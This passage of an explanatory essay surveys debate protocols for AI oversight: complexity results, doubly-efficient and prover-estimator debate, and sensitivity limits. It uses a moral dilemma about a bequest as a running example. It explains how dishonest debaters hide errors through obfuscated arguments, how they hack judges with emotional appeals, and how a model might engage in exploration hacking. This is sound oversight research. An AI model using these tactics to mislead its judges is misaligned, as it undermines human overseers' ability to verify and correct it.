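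Unlike a person's answers, the box's answers don't depend on earlier questions. The box either gives a question the same answer every time or draws each answer afresh from the same distribution. Ruth's view of promises to the dead, however, depended on which argument she heard first. To fit her into the theory, one would have to include the earlier arguments in the question.

The closed box also gives a mathematical reason for having two debaters. When a problem involves no closed box, a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of the answer, and this works for a huge range of problems. The method rewrites the problem as algebra and tests it at values where the original question has no meaning. A person can't answer such a test, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the result is false once the problem involves a closed box. Adding a rival prover, who wins when the other loses,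 solves this.

### Completeness and soundness

A protocol is a set of rules for who speaks when and how the judge decides. In most of these protocols, Alice argues that a claim is true, Bob argues that it is false, and the judge accepts or rejects it. A good protocol has two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest Alice can get the judge to accept it with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
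- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, an honest Bob can hold the probability that the judge accepts it to at most s, whatever Alice does.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. When c is 1 and s is 0, the honest debater always wins. A protocol needs both properties, because a judge who accepts everything gives perfect completeness and a judge who rejects everything gives perfect soundness. Together, the two properties turn the 2018 slogan that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie into a claim that can be proved for a given protocol.

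The two numbers can be modest, because developers can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. Like using a panel of judges, this amplifies even a small advantage.

### From NP to PSPACE

The 2018 result compares debate with simpler kinds of supervision, using three classes of problem. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A large Sudoku puzzle, for example, may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists expect each class to be larger than the one before, though nobody has proved that NP is larger than P.

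A judge with polynomial time and no help can answer questions in P. If one AI model proposes an answer with supporting evidence and the judge checks it directly, the method reaches NP. Now let Bob reply. Alice wins if she has a statement x that the judge, H, still accepts after every possible reply y. In symbols, for a question q:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means "there is an x such that for every y, the judge says yes". Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines because textbooks already show that every PSPACE problem has this alternating form.

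The paper's example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. There are six primes among the numbers from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and she must split that one too.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | True split | Bob challenges |
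|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each of Alice's splits adds up to her total, then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge doesn't need to look at the numbers from 0 to 14, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too, wherever Alice chooses to put the error. If she had truthfully said six, she could have given a true count for any half that Bob challenged, and the debate would have ended at a number she was right about.

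Each round halves the range, so sixteen numbers take four rounds and about a million take twenty. All the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, which nobody could list, take a hundred rounds of addition and one primality test.

Recursive oversight, like debate, reaches PSPACE. This class can be defined equivalently by games of polynomial length or by recursion of polynomial depth. Debate corresponds to the games and iterated amplification to the recursion, so Irving and colleagues expect the two methods to have similar abilities, at least in theory.

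They call all of this an analogy and do not expect any practical AI system to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theory also uses a very simple model of the human. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a blog post that compares oversight methods by the complexity class they reach, assumes a person who reliably solves every problem in P and nothing harder, assisted by models of unlimited capability.

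### What honesty costs the debaters

Bob won the debate about primes because he knew the true count for every half. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. When n is 200, the judge follows only 200 rounds, but Bob needs about 10³⁰ steps to find out which half has the wrong count. Alice, if she is lying, only has to make up numbers that add up. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so lying could still be easier than being honest in practice.

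Doubly-efficient debate removes this problem for a smaller class of questions. It requires both the judge and the honest debater to be efficient, while the dishonest debater may still use unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the oracle gives one fixed answer to each question:

1. Alice carries out the whole program and writes down every step, including her prediction of each human answer.
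2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, with at most one question to a person.

If the program takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the judge asks one question however large T is. In the caffeine review, Bob might say that Alice wrongly threw out study 412, and a person would then look at that study. To get the full result, the judge must also be able to question fresh copies of the debaters that have not seen the rest of the exchange, which stops a liar from adjusting each answer to fit the previous ones.

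The method also works when nobody supplies the plan. Alice can propose one, justify it step by step and then carry it out, and Bob can attack any part of it. The method requires that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument by reading it. Problems that meet this requirement form a much smaller class than PSPACE, but arguably a more useful one, since it covers long plans, contracts and literature reviews.

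#### When people disagree

People would disagree about study 412. The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore lets the oracle answer at random, like a rater picked from a crowd, and Alice must state a probability for each human answer. If she says three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the study and Bob objects, the judge asks a number of raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

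Alice also must not choose how each uncertain answer turns out. In 2018, Irving and colleagues noticed that a liar describing a random process could pick a slightly convenient outcome at every step. Each step would look plausible, but the final result would almost never happen by chance. In the 2023 protocol, Alice and Bob each contribute a random number to every step, and the combination determines the outcome, so neither can steer it.

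The theorem also assumes that small errors in the human answers don't add up to a large error in the result. Formally, the program must be K-Lipschitz, which means that if the probabilities of the human answers all shift by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount.

K can vary widely between programs. A program that asks a hundred questions and returns one of the answers at random has a K of about 1. One that returns yes only if all hundred answers are yes is far more fragile. If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being yes, the program returns yes about 90% of the time. If each answer's chance falls to 98.9%, the program returns yes only about 33% of the time. A change of one percentage point in each answer's probability changes the program's probability of returning yes by about 57 points, so K is at least 57.

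The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the program, so the paper calls it constant when K is fixed. A constant number can still be far more than anyone could collect. In the written protocol, the judge takes 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. Even when K is 1, that comes to about 20 million ratings of a single disputed step. This figure is not an estimate of how many ratings would be needed in practice, because proofs of this kind rarely try to keep such numbers low, and the version that the researchers checked by computer uses different ones.

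#### When the checkable version is too long

An AI system may reach its answer by shortcuts that no person could follow. Brown-Cohen and Irving reply that human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so by a standard assumption in computer science, a version of the argument that humans can check should be only polynomially longer than the AI's own. That can still be too long for Alice to write out. If the length grows as the cube of the number of AI steps, a thousand of those steps become a billion checkable ones.

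The obvious remedy is to write out only the disputed parts, as in the debate about primes. But this allows obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments split up so that nobody can feasibly find the faulty step. The next section covers them.

### A judge with limited patience

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much work an honest debater needs to do. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) had asked when two debaters who only want to win would tell the truth. They call a debate truth-promoting if every optimal strategy leads to the true answer.

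In the model, a world is a long list of features, all of which the debaters can see. Each statement reveals one feature. Debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and punish them. The judge updates beliefs by the rules of probability but does not account for the debaters choosing which features to reveal. The judge will hear only N statements from each side. A debater scores well when the judge's final belief is closer to that debater's answer than to the opponent's.

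If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the honest debater wins, because they can reveal all of them without help. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

For example, two debaters might be asked how likely it is that all ten clauses of a contract are sound, when in fact they all are. The judge starts by thinking that each clause is as likely to be faulty as sound, and each debater gets five statements. The honest debater shows that five clauses are sound, while the opponent uses all five statements on features that have nothing to do with the contract. Five clauses remain unknown, so the judge puts the probability at (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If both debaters foresee this, both will answer 3% at the start, because any other answer loses to it. Because they agree, the judge has no sign that the answer is badly wrong.

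This failure comes from the rules of Kovařík and Carey's model, which only let debaters reveal features one at a time. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice could instead claim that all ten clauses are sound, and Bob would lose unless he could name a faulty one. Kovařík and Carey suggest that letting debaters make broad claims, and holding them to those claims, may be critical to debate's success.

The model works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, roughly like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each argument then shifts the judge's belief, measured in log odds, by a fixed amount, regardless of what the judge has already heard. Each debater does best by using the strongest arguments available, and it doesn't matter who speaks first. Any remaining error comes from evidence that nobody had time to present. If the debaters start with their strongest points, the judge can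 stop as soon as the losing side can no longer catch up.

Kovařík and Carey also show that if swapping the order of the speakers makes a large difference to their scores, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. This supports running debates in both orders, as Ruth's case suggested. But a small difference is little evidence that a debate promotes truth. In the contract debate, the order makes no difference, yet the judge still ends up 97 percentage points from the truth.

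### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also studies how much effort debate requires of the judge. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single 0s and 1s) that a judge has to read from the question and the transcript to decide correctly. The debaters can write as much as they like.

The method treats the judge's full checking procedure as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then points to a gate where her output doesn't follow from the inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. Pointing to one of s gates takes log₂ s bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. That makes 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates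 and 43 bits for one with a trillion.

The main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, for a question n bits long, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a fixed string of extra information supplied for each question length. So if debate can settle a problem efficiently, some form of debate can settle it with the judge reading very little. In the paper's example, the judge would need to read only about 20 bits of a million-bit question. This is close to the minimum for any question of that length whose answer depends on every bit, though a question that needs a larger circuit could take two or three times as many. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read reduces the number very little.

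Most of the 20 bits are an address that tells the judge where to look, so they don't represent 20 human judgements. At that address the judge checks a single logic gate, whereas a person might have to decide whether a study is clearly flawed. The proof also gives the debaters unlimited computing power, as in 2018, and assumes that the judge follows a known procedure without mistakes. The paper leaves open how the count would change if the judge had to ask people about their values.

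### Best strategies and trained models

The claim that debate converges on the truth may mean that the best strategies are honest, or that training produces models that use those strategies. The theorems so far address only the first meaning.

A game is in equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Completeness and soundness are a stronger guarantee, because they mean the honest debater has a strategy that works against every opponent, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, contrast this with a weaker guarantee in some recent protocols, where some reply beats each dishonest strategy, but which reply works may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. They argue that training is much more stable with a dominant strategy, because the honest debater doesn't need a new reply for each new dishonest strategy.

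A model still has to find that strategy and keep using it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could prevent this. Both debaters learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither lies, they get no practice at exposing lies and forget how. Then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes breaks such cycles, but in 2018 the researchers knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle on optimal play.

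*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier results, by Chen and colleagues and by Buzaglo and colleagues, that give efficient learning methods for debaters who play the same game repeatedly. The debaters' average play over time approaches an equilibrium, but the final models may not play it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players can keep cycling through the three moves and still average one third of each. Both results also assume that the equilibrium answer is correct.

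Lechner and colleagues drop the assumption that the debaters know the game. Their debaters must learn how the judge decides one verdict at a time, and they are never told the true answer. In one example, the same question comes up in every round, and a proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments for it. One argument is strong and the other is weak, but the debaters don't know which is which. If the proposer uses the strong argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the responder says. If the proposer uses the weak one, the judge repeats what the responder says.

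Suppose the true answer is Bali. The proposer starts with Alaska and the weak argument, and the responder agrees. The judge then says Alaska. The proposer has won, so it sticks with this choice and is wrong in every later round. This is one of four possible starting choices, so it happens a quarter of the time.

A responder should object here, but the usual training goal, to lose as little as possible in the worst case, doesn't require it. In the worst case the proposer has the true answer and the strong argument, so objecting achieves nothing, and by this measure agreeing is just as good. Lechner and colleagues propose training debaters to minimise regret instead, meaning the losses they could have avoided. A responder who always objects has no regret in this game, and the proposer then finds the right answer after an average of 1.5 losses.

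In another example from Lechner and colleagues, opposing debaters who minimise regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They conclude that cooperative training deserves more attention. However, they assume that cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and debate was designed for cases where nobody knows how to reward that goal directly.

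The safety case by Buhl and colleagues separates two claims. The first is that the system makes few mistakes when it is close to a global equilibrium of the game, which theorems can support. The second is that training has actually reached such an equilibrium. A model may instead settle into a local equilibrium, where no small change helps it, while much better strategies remain untried. It may even deliberately avoid trying them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to get robust guarantees against this, and call it a major gap.

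### What counts as correct when the oracle reports values

All of the theorems about human oracles take the oracle's answers as given. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, states the underlying assumption that the full procedure, with a person answering every question, is already safe and debate only makes it practical.

On factual questions, one could in principle check the oracle's answers against the world. When the oracle reports a person's value judgements, an answer is correct if it follows from that person's simple judgements, combined in the way the program prescribes, and the theorems guarantee only this kind of correctness.

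For example, Ruth might have three possible uses for the £20,000: the memorial, the clinic, or a gift to her brother's widow. Asked about two at a time, she prefers the clinic to the memorial, the memorial to the widow, and the widow to the clinic. People sometimes have circular preferences like this. One program compares the clinic with the memorial, then the winner with the widow, so the widow gets the money. Another starts with the memorial and the widow, so the clinic gets the money. A third starts with the widow and the clinic, so the money goes to the memorial.

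A debate about any one of these programs can be complete and sound, but Ruth still has to choose the program herself. Under the first program, an honest debater can defend the widow against any opponent, and anyone who argues for the clinic will lose. Under the second, the reverse is true.

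## What has been proved about untraceable errors and fallible judges

In theory, an honest debater wins by finding the false step in the opponent's argument and leading the judge to it. Bob could do this in the debate about primes because he knew the true count for every half of the range, so the judge had only one easy question to answer. But in debates between people, debaters have known an argument was wrong and still been unable to find the mistake. Theorists have since worked out which arguments a debate can test despite this problem. They have made much less progress on what happens when the judge gets the last question wrong.

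### How human debaters hid their mistakes

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about puzzles from a physics book. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice was displacing its own weight in water. One debater defended the right answer, the other defended a worse one, and the judge knew less physics than either. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

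Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. The team responded by making debaters break their arguments into short claims and argue about one at a time. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording, deciding what they had meant only after seeing which claim was under attack.

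Cross-examination helped with this. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate, which hasn't seen what came later. A liar must therefore settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting the copy. Human debaters can't be copied, so in one version a teammate who had read only the earlier part answered instead. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

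None of these repairs solved what Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) calls the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the flaw.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. Suppose Alice claims that it is. If she were right, no number from 2 up to its square root would divide it. She splits that range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob would have to know roughly where the factor is to say which, and nobody has published a factorisation of RSA-2048. He can guess, but then Alice splits the half he chose, and he has to guess again. He needs about a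 thousand correct guesses in a row to reach the factor. After one wrong guess, he is challenging a true claim, and he loses. Alice can do all this without knowing where the factor is.

The same trick works without number theory. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle. She asserts A, and also that if A is true, then F is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the "if" statement is false, because F is false. If A is false, her assertion of A is false, but the "if" statement is true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. She then defends each assertion with two more. To defend A, for example, she picks a new unsettled statement B and asserts that if B is true, then A is true. She also asserts that if this "if" statement is true, then A is true. When A is true, both new assertions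 are true, and when A is false, exactly one of them is false. Each round therefore doubles the number of assertions without adding to the number of false ones. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false. If every unsettled statement was as likely to be true as false, a judge who checks one assertion has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

A judge can't reject Alice's argument whenever Bob says that it must contain a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say this about any long argument, including a correct one. Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA example would fool anyone in practice, since Bob could explain that finding factors is hard and that his failure to find one proves nothing. But they built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no such giveaway in those. They compared these with two honest arguments,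 each of which already had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. The debaters' probabilities for a single step differed by at most 4 percentage points, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. A person can split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, and a wrong final answer may look just like a right one until somebody works through the entire tree of sub-questions.

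Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can be trusted only if random checking would find a flaw. It would do so when the argument is short or when overturning the argument would take many flaws. Doubly-efficient debate handles arguments short enough for Alice to write out in full. Later protocols try to handle much longer arguments, provided that a few errors cannot overturn them.

### Prover-estimator debate

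Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, present a protocol, first released in June 2025, in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. To make money from the debate, so to speak, Alice has to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong:

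1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward that is larger on average the more Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules work out what these new probabilities imply for the claim above. If they differ from Bob's earlier figure in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, she pays him.
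5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate continues with it for higher stakes.
6. At the bottom, a person answers the remaining question, and the rules compare Bob's last probability with that answer.

Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime. This time she splits the range into ten parts that are equally likely to contain the factor. Bob says that one of them contains it, but he doesn't know which, so each part is 90% likely to be free of factors. This is consistent with his opening statement that the number is not prime, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two. If she picks one part and says that 90% is too low, nine times out of ten she will be right and gain a little, and one time in ten she will be wrong and lose nine times as much. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never finds the factor.

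Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who gives probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, using only somewhat more computing power than she does.

#### Stability

An honest Alice can win too, but only with a stable argument. Suppose each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may be linked in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. When ρ is low, small doubts about the sub-claims can cause only a small doubt about the conclusion.

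A long proof shows why the protocol needs this condition. If Alice presents a correct proof with a hundred steps, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that he doesn't know which. He gives each step a 99% chance of being right, so Alice can't point to an error larger than one percentage point, yet he is completely wrong about the conclusion. The judge would see the same thing if the proof contained one untraceable mistake, so the protocol rejects both proofs. An honest Alice therefore needs at least one stable argument for her answer, though she may also have any number of unstable ones that she doesn't use.

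Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be low where people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in law and much of science. Mathematical proofs are the obvious exception. The researchers suggest that debaters could write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and debate only the fuzzier claims.

The first version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to others. The July 2026 revision instead uses the probability of each sub-claim taken alone, and credits the repair to the three of its authors who later wrote the October protocol described below.

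#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over a range of questions. Alice may still gain by lying on a particular question, as long as she doesn't gain by lying on average. This may be enough for training, because a model learns from its average reward. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to settle a decision with a single debate.

The proof also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses the best reply. The leader picks the strategy that does best given that reply. Here Alice leads and Bob follows. For every dishonest strategy Alice could choose, Bob has a strategy that beats it on average, but he may need a different one for each.

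The theorem gives no practical way to find Bob. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which would take an impossible amount of computing, and then shows that the result is reasonably small. It guarantees this only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts, because the bound on Bob's size contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. With ten sub-claims this factor is about a billion, and with ninety-nine it is about 10⁸⁹. A better proof might lower the bound, but for now the theorem is of little use for a question that rests on ninety-nine studies.

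Developers could at least notice some failures. If the models fail to find stable arguments that they can complete, Alice's average payoff falls below a threshold that the theory specifies.

### A protocol that rejects sensitive arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It lets Bob reject an argument on the grounds that too much depends on each part of it.

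Their example is an AI agent, Alice, who has completed a research project in social science and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the relevant published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most half of the papers support it, so she must have misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. Those misreported papers are all among the two thirds that she listed as supportive. If Bob picks one of these at random, he catches her with a probability of at least

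(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Bob doesn't need any idea which papers she lied about. Ten independent checks would catch her about 94% of the time.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. A single false report is enough to turn a minority into a majority, so one random check may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers do support her.

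The same calculation works for any number of papers on her list:

| Papers Alice lists as supportive, out of 99 | Fewest false reports if her conclusion is wrong | Chance that one random check catches her | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |

The last column is one divided by the chance of catching her. For rules other than a simple majority, Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which gives the same figures here.

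#### The definition

A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if they all changed together, would reverse the conclusion. When Alice lists 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more, so that for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that anyone can hand out under this rule:

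fbs = max Σ w(B), where for every sub-claim i, the sum of w(B) over all blocks B containing i is at most 1

If the conclusion depends on every one of a hundred steps, each step is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 100. With 66 supportive papers out of 99, the blocks overlap heavily, which limits their total weight to 66/17, or about 3.9.

The fractional block sensitivity is also the smallest total Bob can reach if he gives each sub-claim i a number t(i) of zero or more and the numbers in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. He uses the numbers that reach this minimum and picks one sub-claim, with probability proportional to its number. In the example, he gives 1/17 to each of the 66 papers on Alice's list and 0 to the rest, so he picks from her list at random. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, so their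 numbers add up to at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/fbs.

An argument has low fractional block sensitivity exactly when it is stable in the sense that prover-estimator debate requires, so the new protocol covers the same problems.

#### Several levels

Each paper may itself need an argument to show that it is sound. The full protocol therefore repeats the process:

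1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. Her answers must lead to her conclusion under the agreed rule, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above the limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using the probabilities just described, and the debate moves to it.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

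If the original claim is false, Bob has a chance of at least 1/ρ of moving to a false sub-claim each time. The chance that he ends at a false sub-claim, or that Alice has already lost, is at least 1/ρᵈ.

With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, the complete argument ends in 99³ = 970,299 small questions. If ρ is 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a false claim. About 190 debates, each needing one human judgement, would raise this to 95%. The saving disappears if the argument is sensitive. If ρ is 50, for example, the minimum chance per debate falls to 1 in 125,000.

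This guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is a dominant strategy. But an honest Alice still has to know the right answer to every sub-claim she puts forward. The debaters also have to agree in advance on a rule for how the sub-claims settle the main claim, such as "believe what most papers support", and a person has to be able to see that the rule is a good one.

#### The lower bound

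Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. They consider an argument with d levels, in which every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the small questions at the bottom are different. To be right with probability 1 − δ, whatever people's answers turn out to be, a checker needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ answers. If ρ is 4, d is 3 and the risk of error is 10%, the checker needs at least 52 answers (0.8 × 64 = 51.2, rounded up). This count includes the questions that Bob puts to his own model of human judgement. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge can ask a single question only because the debaters have already asked themselves many.

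The proof compares two imaginary groups of people that give different answers to only a few of the small questions. Those few differences are enough to reverse the conclusion, but a checker who asks none of those questions can't tell which group is answering.

Any such pattern of answers is possible with a black box, but real people are more predictable. Someone who thinks that promises to the dead don't matter will probably give similar answers to many related questions. A checker who knew such regularities could rule out many patterns and might need fewer answers. Li and colleagues doubt that the algebraic methods used for problems without a black box will carry over to people, because those methods would require something like reading the code behind a person's judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would be enough. Psychology might be a better place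 to look for such an assumption than complexity theory.

### When the judge is wrong

The protocols so far assume that people answer the small questions at the bottom correctly. Buhl and colleagues treat good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements, and a protocol could meet one without the other.

The definition of stability gives a rough idea of how much damage wrong answers can do. If every small question at the bottom has up to a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, and ρ is 4, a claim one level up could have up to a 4% chance of being wrong, rising to 16% two levels up and 64% three levels up. These are worst cases, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. Random slips will hardly affect a majority of 99 papers, but mistakes that come from a shared bias aren't random.

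Irving notes that if people are systematically biased, the full procedure that a debate is meant to shorten can itself fail, whatever rules the debate uses.

#### Allowing for a share of errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes a way to shift some of this burden onto the debate. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. With unlimited debaters, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

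Suppose ε is 1% and Alice is arguing that Ruth should keep her promise and build the memorial. Bob marks every question about what people owe to the dead, which probably make up far less than 1% of the questions people are asked. Alice can no longer rely on anyone's opinion about such promises, so she needs another argument, such as one based on what the memorial would mean to the widow or the village. If she finds one, her conclusion doesn't depend on whether people are biased about the dead. Otherwise she loses, even if people's views about the dead are sound.

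Bob could never list all the questions he wants to mark. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob after he sees the main question and asking the copy about each question separately. The judge can then test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. A drawback is that Bob has to think through nearly everything before the debate starts.

It also matters which questions the 1% refers to. People might be right about 99% of the questions they usually meet, while trained debaters steer every debate towards the remaining 1%. Developers can see from the transcripts which questions debates end up on, but they would still have to assume that people are mostly right about those questions. That assumption is more plausible for the usual mix of questions, but Irving says that this mix may not be known.

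#### Who measures ε?

Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. But experimenters can count errors only if they know the right answers, and many of the questions that people would have to judge have no ground truth.

Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's marks, and gave an analogy from computer science. No program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose the debaters have a magic box that can, and are arguing about one program. Bob can mark every question that bears on that program, because those questions are a tiny share of all possible questions about programs. Alice then wins only if she could have proved her answer without the box. Bob can aim his marks this way in the written protocol, because he sees the main question before he chooses them. Ruth's case looks similar,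 since a narrow moral question may depend on judgements that come up almost nowhere else.

Irving replied with two suggestions for choosing ε. Developers could get better answers to some questions from larger teams with more expertise and more time, then count how often ordinary judges disagree with those answers. This requires knowing the mix of questions, which he admits is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they want done, then lower it a little. He concedes that this sets ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

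Neither suggestion helps much with questions of value. A larger team can correct a layperson's mistake about physics, but a team that shares the layperson's prejudice will report an error rate near zero. If the team disagrees with the layperson about promises to the dead, somebody has to decide which of them is wrong. Raising ε until the work gets worse shows how much caution is practical for developers, which is useful but has no fixed relation to how often people are wrong.

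Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single number is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, ill, rushed or under pressure, and somebody being manipulated makes mistakes in a predictable direction. In the post, Irving sets aside errors whose location is known, hoping that other methods can handle them. But with manipulation, the debaters may know where the errors are when the developers don't.

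### Judge hacking and juries

A low error rate gives little protection against debaters who train on the judge's verdicts. If a judge is wrong in 5% of debates purely by chance, the honest debater wins the other 95%, and training rewards honesty. But suppose another judge is wrong equally often, always because a debater has appealed to grief. A dishonest debater who discovers this can appeal to grief every time, and the share of wrong verdicts can rise from 5% to nearly all, even though the judge hasn't changed.

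Replacing the single judge with a jury can help if its members fall for different tricks. If three of nine jurors are swayed by grief, three by a confident tone and three by technical language, each trick wins only three votes when used alone. But if six of the nine are swayed by grief, the jury is as easy to fool as a single judge, and more expensive. A debater with enough space might also use all three tricks at once, so a varied jury protects best when the tricks interfere with each other or the rules keep statements short.

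In practice, jurors' errors can overlap a great deal. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges reached 72% accuracy by majority vote, where independent errors would have given about 94%. On questions of value, jurors from different backgrounds may have different values as well as different weaknesses, so replacing some of them can change both the standard that debaters have to meet and the chance of meeting it dishonestly.

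### Are moral arguments stable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the hope that questions divide into those that need exact proofs and those that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence. Moral arguments may fit either description, depending on how people think moral reasons combine.

Ruth could count reasons, as Alice counted papers. If 66 out of 99 equally weighty reasons favour the clinic, the conclusion holds despite a fair number of mistakes, and a debate can test it with little work. If 50 favour the clinic and 49 favour the memorial, one mistake can reverse it. Questions often remain contested because the reasons are closely balanced, so the theory's guarantees are often weakest for contested questions.

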